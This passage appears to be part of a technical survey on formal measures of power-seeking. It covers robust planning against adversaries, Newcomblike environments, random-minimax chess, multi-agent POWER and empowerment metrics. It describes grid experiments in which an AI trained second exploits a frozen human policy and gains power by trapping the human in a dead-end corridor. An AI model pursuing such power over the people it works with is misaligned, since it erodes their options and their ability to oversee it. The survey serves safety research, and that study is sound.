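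Garrido-Merchán gives a small example in which this reverses the choice. Each of two actions leads to either a state worth 10 or a state worth nothing. The first reaches the good state with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and the second with probability exactly 0.7. At the midpoint of that range, the first action is worth 7.5 and the second 7. In the worst case the first is worth 6, so the robust planner takes the second.

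His Proposition 7.8 shows that such a planner is playing a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The opponent sees the agent's action and then picks the probabilities from the set. The result requires that the opponent can choose separately for each state and action, and that each set is closed, bounded and convex. If the opponent must choose before it sees the action, the agent may need to randomise. For example, the earlier guard, who can watch only one exit, always catches the agent if he sees its choice first. If he must choose before seeing it, an agent that picks its exit by tossing a coin escapes half the time.

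In a robust MDP, the set of possible kernels is the same for every goal, but the opponent's choice of kernel depends on the agent's rewards. The guard who closes the preferred exit is a worst-case opponent who can only close exits. A guard who could also use the jail would send the agent to the worst of B, C and Z, and going right would be optimal with probability 1/4.

Extra exits on the right still make right more likely to be optimal, but a guard who knows the agent's goal can lower that probability more by closing the same number of exits. Suppose there are $n$ exits on the right, each leading to its own room, and the guard closes $k$ of them before the agent chooses. If he ignores the goal, right is optimal with probability $(n-k)/(n-k+1)$. If he closes the agent's $k$ favourites among them, the best exit left on the right is its next favourite, and the probability is $(n-k)/(n+1)$.

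| Exits on the right | Exits the guard closes | Guard ignores the goal | Guard closes the favourites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 9/11 |
| 10 | 5 | 5/6 | 5/11 |
| 10 | 9 | 1/2 | 1/11 |

Against a guard who knows the goal, right is the more likely choice only if more than half of all the rooms, counting room A, remain open on the right.

A version of the swap argument still works if it accounts for the opponent's choices as well as the agent's. Suppose every plan on the left has a relabelled counterpart on the right that gives the opponent no extra outcomes to choose from. Then the worst case on the right under the swapped rewards is at least as good as the worst case on the left under the original rewards, and the rest of the argument holds. In the fork, this condition is met only if left and right are exchanged, because the opponent has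 one outcome available when the agent goes left and two when it goes right.

### Environments that react to the policy

Others may also respond to the agent's policy, meaning what it is disposed to do, as opposed to its goal or past actions. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a self-driving car on trial picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which it has picked, so they behave the same either way, and careful driving performs well. If the manufacturer then sells thousands of cars that are always careful, people learn that they can cut in front of them. Journeys then take longer than the trial predicted, and careful driving loses some of its safety benefit.

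Bell and colleagues model this with a Newcomblike decision process, in which transitions and rewards depend on the state, the action and the policy. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box only if it expects the agent not to take a second, transparent box. In their version, if the agent takes only the opaque box with probability $x$, that box contains 10 with probability $x$ and is otherwise empty. The transparent box always contains 5. For any fixed policy, taking both boxes yields 5 more than taking only the opaque box, but the policy's average reward is $10x + 5(1-x) = 5 + 5x$, which is highest when the agent always takes only the opaque box.

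The ordinary Bellman optimality equation fails here because the best policy uses an action that looks worse whenever single actions are compared. Bell and colleagues prove that a learner that estimates the value of each action, explores enough and becomes greedy can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy, meaning that every action it takes is best when the environment is responding to that policy. In Newcomb's problem, this policy always takes both boxes and earns 5 instead of 10. A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to changes in the policy, but some learners never converge to one.

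Even so, the list of things the agent can achieve doesn't depend on its goal. Each policy produces one visit distribution, whatever the state rewards are, so the swap argument can still apply if the list includes randomised policies. Suppose the guard in the fork can predict the agent's policy and closes each exit with the same probability that the agent picks it. An agent that wants room B can always pick C. The guard then closes exit C, and the agent comes out in B. The agent can reach either room with certainty, so right is optimal with probability 2/3, twice as high as with the guard who knows its goal.

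A learner like those Bell and colleagues study could easily miss this. Once its policy is fixed, picking B and picking C lead to room B equally often, because the guard's choice determines where the agent comes out. The two actions always have the same estimated value, so the estimates give the learner no reason to move towards the better policy. If it ends up picking between them at random, going right is worth the average of the two rooms, so with uniform rewards it is the better choice only half the time.

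*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites such failures as a reason to evaluate whole policies directly. It implements an agent that plans for the worst case in single-state bandit problems and in Newcomb-like problems. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) consider environments that simulate the agent and react to what it would do, even if it never does it. Again, simulating the policy is a problem for the swap argument only if the simulator also reads the goal.

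### Random goals in chess

An old experiment in computer chess suggests that options can remain generally useful even when an opponent works against the agent, despite the example of the goal-aware guard. Beal and Smith (1994) had a chess program score positions with random numbers instead of judging how good they were, and found that it played better the further it looked ahead.

Smith (2000), in *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains*, reprints the study with its full results. The program searched every sequence of moves up to a fixed depth and gave each final position a random score. It then worked backwards by *minimax*, taking the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on its opponent's. The opposing program searched to the same depth but scored every unfinished position as zero, so it usually moved at random. Both programs could detect checkmate within their search,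 which ruled out the explanation that only one of them could find a forced win.

Beal and Smith repeated the test with two programs that also counted the pieces on the board, where random numbers only broke ties between positions with equal material. In a third version, the piece count looked ahead through possible captures. The figures are the random program's percentage scores, with a draw worth half a win:

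| Search depth (moves by either side) | Random numbers only | With a piece count | With captures examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.2 | 50.3 | 49.6 |
| 2 | 55.1 | 56.1 | 60.4 |
| 3 | 61.3 | 55.7 | 85.5 |
| 4 | 96.1 | 82.2 | 81.3 |
| 5 | 100 | 63.7 | 97.0 |

Each figure up to depth 4 comes from 1,000 games. At depth 5 there were 200 games, or 600 with the piece count. The gain isn't steady, and with the piece count it falls sharply from depth 4 to depth 5. Smith attributes such swings to which side moves last in the search. But at every depth beyond 1, the random program scored more than half.

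Smith's explanation is *mobility*, the number of moves available to a player. The highest of many random scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few, so the program favours positions where it will have many moves, and in chess those positions tend to be better. This resembles the argument for power-seeking, except that the search also assumes an opponent who knows the program's scores and minimises them.

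In *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*, Levene and Fenner assume that positions at the same depth after a given first move all offer the same number of moves. They show that if one first move gives the opponent no more choices than another at every later turn, gives the player no fewer, and differs from it in the number of choices on at least one turn, then random minimax is more likely to choose it.

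At a depth of two, this agrees with the guarded fork. Room A corresponds to a move that leaves the opponent one reply, and the hub to one that leaves him two. The minimum of two random scores tends to be lower than a single score, so the program tends to choose the move that leaves fewer replies, going left with probability 2/3.

The fork ends there, while a chess player moves again. Suppose each exit from the hub leads to a corridor with $m$ rooms, and the agent chooses among them after the guard has sent it down the worse corridor. With independent rewards, right is optimal with probability

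$$\int_0^1 (1-u^m)^2\,du = 1 - \frac{2}{m+1} + \frac{1}{2m+1}.$$

This is 1/3 for one room per corridor, 8/15 for two and 9/14 for three. A second choice after the guard has acted is enough to restore the tendency to go right, but not the guarantee for every orbit. If one room has a reward of 1 and every other state has 0, the guard can keep the agent out of that room unless it is room A, so going left is the only choice that is ever strictly better.

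The order of choices matters more than the number of final outcomes. In one of Levene and Fenner's examples, the player chooses between two moves that each lead to six final positions. After one move, the opponent has two replies and the player then has three moves. After the other, the opponent has three replies and the player then has two moves. If the scores are continuous, so that ties don't occur, the move that gives the opponent two replies is better about 75 per cent of the time. In another example, one move leads to two final positions and the other leads to six. The opponent has no choice after the move that leads to two, and with continuous scores that move is better 55 per cent of the time.

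The chess results are also weaker evidence about real opposition than they first appear. The program's search assumed an opponent who minimised the random scores, but the actual opponent scored unfinished positions as zero and did not try to lower the random scores. The results also measure games won, so they show that seeking mobility helps a program win at chess. They do not show how well the program achieved high random scores against a player trying to keep them low.

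Some games may not reward mobility in this way. In *An Answer* (Kaindl and Beal, 1994), Beal expected the effect in essentially all games that people like to play, but saw a difficulty with Go. In Go, the number of available moves is roughly the number of empty points, which is the same for both players and falls steadily whoever is winning. He thought the effect would reappear if the program also counted captured stones, but he hadn't tried it. Levene and Fenner add that searching deeper doesn't always help, because a move that offers more choice in the near future may offer less later.

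The theorem also concerns the other player's options. An agent that has random goals and expects opposition tends to choose moves that leave its opponent fewer replies, even though its goals don't refer to the opponent. If the other player shared the agent's goal, the same reasoning would favour leaving that player more choices, since the best of many replies tends to be better than the best of a few.

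## Measuring power with the other agents held fixed

Turner and colleagues defined POWER for one agent in a fixed environment. Researchers have extended it to games in two ways, both of which hold the other players' policies fixed during the measurement.

Jacob Stavrianos and Turner, writing as midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, started with games that last one round. Each player has a private *type*, which determines its reward function. Chance draws the types from a distribution that everyone knows, and the players then act simultaneously. A strategy $\sigma_i$ gives player $i$'s action probabilities for each type it might have. Player $i$'s POWER is

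$$\mathrm{POWER}(i,\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})\right],$$

where $f_i$ is the expected reward from action $a_i$, given the player's own type and everyone else's strategies. In other words, it is what a best response earns, averaged over the player's possible goals. On a team project, your POWER is highest if your teammates do whatever you ask and lowest if they sabotage whatever you try.

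### The constant-sum theorem

A game is *constant-sum* if the players' rewards always add up to the same number, $c$. In such a game, the players' POWER adds up to at least $c$, and to exactly $c$ only if their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

To prove this, compare each player's best response with what the player actually does. The best response earns at least as much, so a player's POWER is at least its expected reward. Adding this up over the players gives

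$$\sum_i \mathrm{POWER}(i,\sigma) \;\ge\; \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[r_i(t_i,a)\right] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i r_i(t_i,a)\right] \;=\; c.$$

The two sides are equal exactly when every player is playing a best response, as in a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, the sum exceeds $c$ by the total of what each player could gain by being the only one to switch strategies.

For example, either of two chess beginners could easily win by playing perfectly against the other, so both have the power to win, although they can't both win. We can put exact numbers on the example of the guard who can watch only one exit. Suppose the agent gets 1 if it slips past him and he gets 1 if he catches it, so $c = 1$.

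| Guard watches exit B | Agent picks exit B | Agent's POWER | Guard's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | Half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 70 per cent of the time | 60 per cent of the time | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Always | Always | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the bottom row, the guard catches the agent every time, but the agent could escape every time by picking exit C. The agent's POWER holds the guard's strategy fixed and the guard's POWER holds the agent's fixed, so the two figures describe situations that can't both happen.

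The theorem also covers opponents who know the agent's goal. With two players, each player's reward is $c$ minus the other's, so a player who knows its own reward function can work out its opponent's. Suppose the agent has reached the hub and is equally likely to want room B or room C, and the guard gets 1 if he keeps the agent out of the room it wants. If he always closes the exit to that room, the agent's POWER is 0 and his is 1. If he always closes exit B, whichever room the agent wants, the agent's POWER rises to 1/2 while his stays at 1. The swap argument fails against a guard who knows the agent's goal, but each player's POWER still has a definite value.

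### Objections to the definition

In the comments on the post, Adam Shimi found the theorem rather obvious, since better play in a game of opposed interests leaves the others less room to get what they want. Turner replied that he hadn't found it obvious. He had first thought of measuring what a player could enforce against everyone else's best efforts, and had expected the players' POWER always to add up to the constant. Shimi then worked out that this expectation fails because POWER measures how well a player could do if the others kept their strategies fixed, not the player's prospects of winning. He then liked the definition somewhat more, but pointed out that the modeller now has to infer the other players' strategies, which the worst-case version wouldn't have required.

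Daniel Kokotajlo objected that total POWER increases as everyone plays worse, which comes close to implying that everyone would be better off playing badly. He suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner thought this would be misleading, because it would make a quantity that isn't constant-sum look as if it were. He argued that bad play does give other players opportunities and that intuitions about power are wrong on this point, but Kokotajlo was not persuaded.

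The guard example favours Turner. In the bottom row of the table, the guard wins every time but each player has half of the total, so the share doesn't identify who is doing well either. In a zero-sum game, the total at equilibrium is zero, so the shares are undefined.

Turner also noted that the definition leaves out what an agent gains by changing another agent's strategy. In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel gains by forcing the other driver to swerve. A measure that holds the other driver's strategy fixed excludes this gain.

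### Several equilibria, several answers

Stavrianos and Turner proposed a principle of *power-scarcity*, that gaining POWER tends to come at another player's expense. They proved only the constant-sum case. At the other extreme, where all players have identical rewards, they suspected that total POWER equals the sum of each player's best-case POWER.

This can't be true of every strategy profile. In Garrido-Merchán's game, two partners each get 10, 6 or 4 if they both choose the first, second or third action, respectively. If both choose the third, neither can get more than 4 by switching alone, so each has a POWER of 4, compared with 10 in the best case.

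All three matching pairs are Nash equilibria, so even a modeller who assumes equilibrium play has to choose among POWER values of 10, 6 and 4. This problem doesn't arise in a two-player constant-sum game, because each player's expected reward is the same in every equilibrium. In other games, a definition of POWER that uses each player's value at equilibrium also needs a rule for choosing the equilibrium.

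### A human who learns first and an AI that learns second

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, avoided this choice by training the agents in a fixed order. They place two agents, a "human" and an "AI", on a grid and draw a reward function for each. The human first learns an optimal policy while the AI moves at random, as if nobody had built it yet. Harris and Suo then freeze the human's policy and train the AI to respond optimally to it. They justify this order by assuming that a powerful AI would learn much faster than people do.

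The human's POWER at a joint state $s$, which records both agents' positions, is

$$\mathrm{POWER}_H(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V_H^{\pi_H}(s \mid \pi_A) - R_H(s)\right],$$

where the average runs over pairs of reward functions and the policies $\pi_H$ and $\pi_A$ that result from them. The AI's POWER has the same form with the roles exchanged. The AI is playing a best response, so its POWER is the single-agent measure averaged over many induced MDPs, one for each goal the human might have. The human's policy was optimal only against a randomly moving AI, so its POWER measures how well an outdated policy performs.

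The smallest experiment used a three-by-three grid, with 81 joint states. The agents could share a cell and couldn't obstruct each other. When both had the same reward function, they had the same POWER in every state. The human had slightly more POWER in a corner with the AI at the centre (0.921) than at the centre with the AI in a corner (0.914), because the AI was better placed at the centre to pursue their shared goal.

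When the human's and the AI's reward functions were independent, the human tended to have less POWER in states where the AI had more options. Across the 81 states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.5. Harris calls this *instrumental misalignment by default*, because the agents value opposing situations even though their goals are unrelated.

For goals in between, the experimenters drew the same reward function for both agents with probability $\beta$ and independent ones otherwise, so $\beta$ is the correlation between their rewards. The correlation between the agents' POWER reached zero at a $\beta$ of about 0.2. That threshold depends on how the experimenters mixed the two cases. Reward correlation is also a crude measure of alignment, since it can be high overall even if the AI's favourite states are the human's worst.

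### The maze

Harris and Suo repeated the experiment with independent goals in a maze of 31 cells, which has 961 joint states. They then added a rule that the agents could not occupy the same cell, so one could block the other's way. This left 930 states. The correlations between the agents' POWER were

| Discount rate | Agents can overlap | Agents can't overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
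| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents and increased it between far-sighted ones. Short-sighted agents mostly care about their next move, and a neighbour blocks one of the moves available to them. Both therefore have less POWER when they are next to each other, so they share an interest in keeping apart.

The human can lose POWER even when the negative correlation weakens. In one pair of states, the human stands in the same place, while the AI is either beside it in a corridor or further off at a junction. Under the rule, the correlation was closer to zero, but the human's POWER fell from 0.680 to 0.640 with the AI in the corridor and from 0.653 to 0.651 with the AI at the junction.

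In the far-sighted case, the AI had its highest POWER when the human was in the dead-end corridor in the maze's upper right corner and the AI was close enough to block the way out. The human's POWER was low in those states. As the experimenters raised the discount rate, signs that the AI could trap the human appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above 0.9, which surprised them.

### What freezing contributes

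In most of these experiments, the AI's POWER hardly depended on the human's position, but the human's POWER clearly depended on the AI's position. Harris and Suo attribute this to the AI's ability to exploit the human's fixed, deterministic policy by predicting every move and planning around it.

A one-step model gives the same asymmetry. The human picks a row of a table and the AI picks a column, and each agent's reward for each cell is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1. The human has prepared for an AI that picks columns at random, so it picks the row with the higher average reward for itself. The AI knows which row the human will pick and chooses the column that gives the AI the most reward in that row.

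| Human's moves | AI's moves | Human's POWER | AI's POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The AI's POWER depends only on how many moves the AI has. A human with two moves loses POWER when the AI gains a second move. The correlation over the four cases is about −0.17.

If the human could predict the AI's reply to each row, it would in effect be choosing between two cells. Its POWER in the bottom row would then be 0.67, and the correlation would be exactly zero. To predict the reply, the human would have to know the AI's goal. In a single step, a human who doesn't know the goal can do no better than a frozen one. Over many steps, a human who isn't frozen could learn the AI's habits by watching. In the maze, such a human might learn to stay out of the dead end.

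The negative correlations also depend on how the experimenters drew the rewards. Each agent has a separate random reward for every joint position, so the human faces a new set of rewards whenever the AI moves. Harris and Suo note that this is how the agents affect each other when they can pass through one another.

If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell and the agents were allowed to overlap, neither would have any reason to take account of the other. The human's POWER would depend only on the human's position, and the AI's only on the AI's position. Since every position of one occurs with every position of the other, the correlation across the joint states would be exactly zero. The correlations of −0.5 on the small grid, and −0.54 and −0.32 in the maze, therefore depend on giving each agent a reward that depends as much on the other's position as on its own. The no-overlap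 rule does let the agents obstruct each other, but an AI whose reward depended only on its own position would have less reason to guard a dead end.

When the human's policy is held fixed and the two agents' goals are independent, the human's policy doesn't depend on the AI's goal, so the AI faces the same transition kernel whatever that goal is. This preserves the premise that the goal-aware guard violated. The premise fails if the goals are correlated, because the human's policy then tends to vary with the AI's goal. For the human, it fails even when the goals are independent, because the AI optimises against the human's policy, which reflects the human's goal.

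Harris and Suo describe their evidence as anecdotal examples and existence proofs, not a systematic study. They expect real rewards to be sparser than the uniform ones they used. They trained the human against an AI with a random policy, and in early tests, using a deterministic policy instead tended to leave the human easier to exploit. Because the AI always learns second, with complete knowledge of the human's policy, we can learn little from the model about two players who learn at similar speeds.

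*The Veto Variable* cites POWERplay, this project's software, as having made power-seeking incentives measurable in multi-agent settings. That is accurate for settings where one agent has stopped learning. The experiments don't test how much of the effect would remain if the human could respond.

### Newer measures

Later measures handle the other agents' behaviour in different ways. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, want a robot to protect human power, so they need a measure the robot can calculate. They count the goals a person could attain, giving more weight to reliable ones:

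$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} V_h(s,g)^2,$$

where $V_h(s,g)$ is the probability that person $h$ attains goal $g$ when trying to. A free choice among $k$ certain outcomes is worth $\log_2 k$ bits.

The robot works out how people will behave before it chooses its own policy. It assumes that they have fixed beliefs about one another and expect the worst from the robot, within any limits it has committed itself to. Heitzig and Potham use this order because there may be several equilibria, which is also Harris's reason, and because this order avoids non-stationary learning.

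Suppose a fully rational person is at the hub of the fork, a robot takes the guard's place, and the possible goals are the four final states. If the robot has committed itself to standing aside, the person can reach room B or room C at will and has 1 bit of power. If the robot stands aside without having committed itself, the worst-case assumption leads the person to expect both exits to fail and pick one at random. The person then reaches the desired room half the time and has $\log_2(\tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = -1$ bit. The commitment therefore raises the person's power by two bits, and Heitzig and Potham designed the measure to create this kind of incentive.

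But a robot that has committed itself to jailing the person leaves them with 0 bits, because one outcome is certain. The measure ranks certain jail above freedom that the person doesn't trust, because it gives reliable outcomes a higher score and counts jail as a goal like any other.

A revised version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), allows people to adapt to what the robot has done so far, because the state records it. They still don't respond to the robot's policy, which they can't observe. This is the augmented-state reduction, with the robot as the single agent and people's reactions as part of the kernel. It avoids the problem of several equilibria, provided the modeller knows how people with each goal would react to each history. The theory also requires a finite game in which no state recurs. Heitzig and Potham leave empirical tests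 to a companion paper.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) measures power repeatedly while one agent learns. Its grids contain an assistant, the user it helps and a bystander. The paper uses *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence the states that follow. Training never rewards the assistant for the bystander's empowerment, so any loss of it is a side effect. The researchers judge whether the assistant has disempowered anyone by comparing it with one that moves at random.

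Two game theory papers measure a player's power by averaging over the other players' possible preferences. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) counts the outcomes a player can bring about given the others' preferences. In a yes-or-no vote, a decisive voter can bring about either outcome and any other voter only one, so the expected number is 1 plus the probability of being decisive. For one of three voters under majority rule, that is 1.5 if the other two vote at random. *Mapping Power Relations* (2025) measures how much one player can help or harm another. Both papers connect their measures to the standard indices of voting power.

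All these measures depend on what the others do or are likely to do, so they can miss a threat that nobody carries out. If the guard at the hub always stands aside, the agent's POWER is the same as if he weren't there. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define player $j$'s power over player $i$ as the amount $j$ could reduce $i$'s expected return by acting against $i$ for one step, even if $j$ never does so. The idle guard's power over an agent on its way to room B equals everything the agent expects to gain there.

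Li and Dennis let all the players adapt. Each player maximises its reward minus $\lambda$ times the power that others have over it. In one of their games, a risky action gives a reward of 3, which the other player can reduce to 0, while a safe action always gives a reward of 2. The safe action is better when $\lambda$ is above 1/3. Li and Dennis prove that every finite Markov game with a time limit has an equilibrium in which all players make this trade-off optimally.

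There can still be more than one equilibrium. In the partners' game, all three matching pairs remain equilibria at $\lambda = 0.1$. A partner who turned hostile could reduce the other's payoff by 30 in the first, 26 in the second and 4 in the third.
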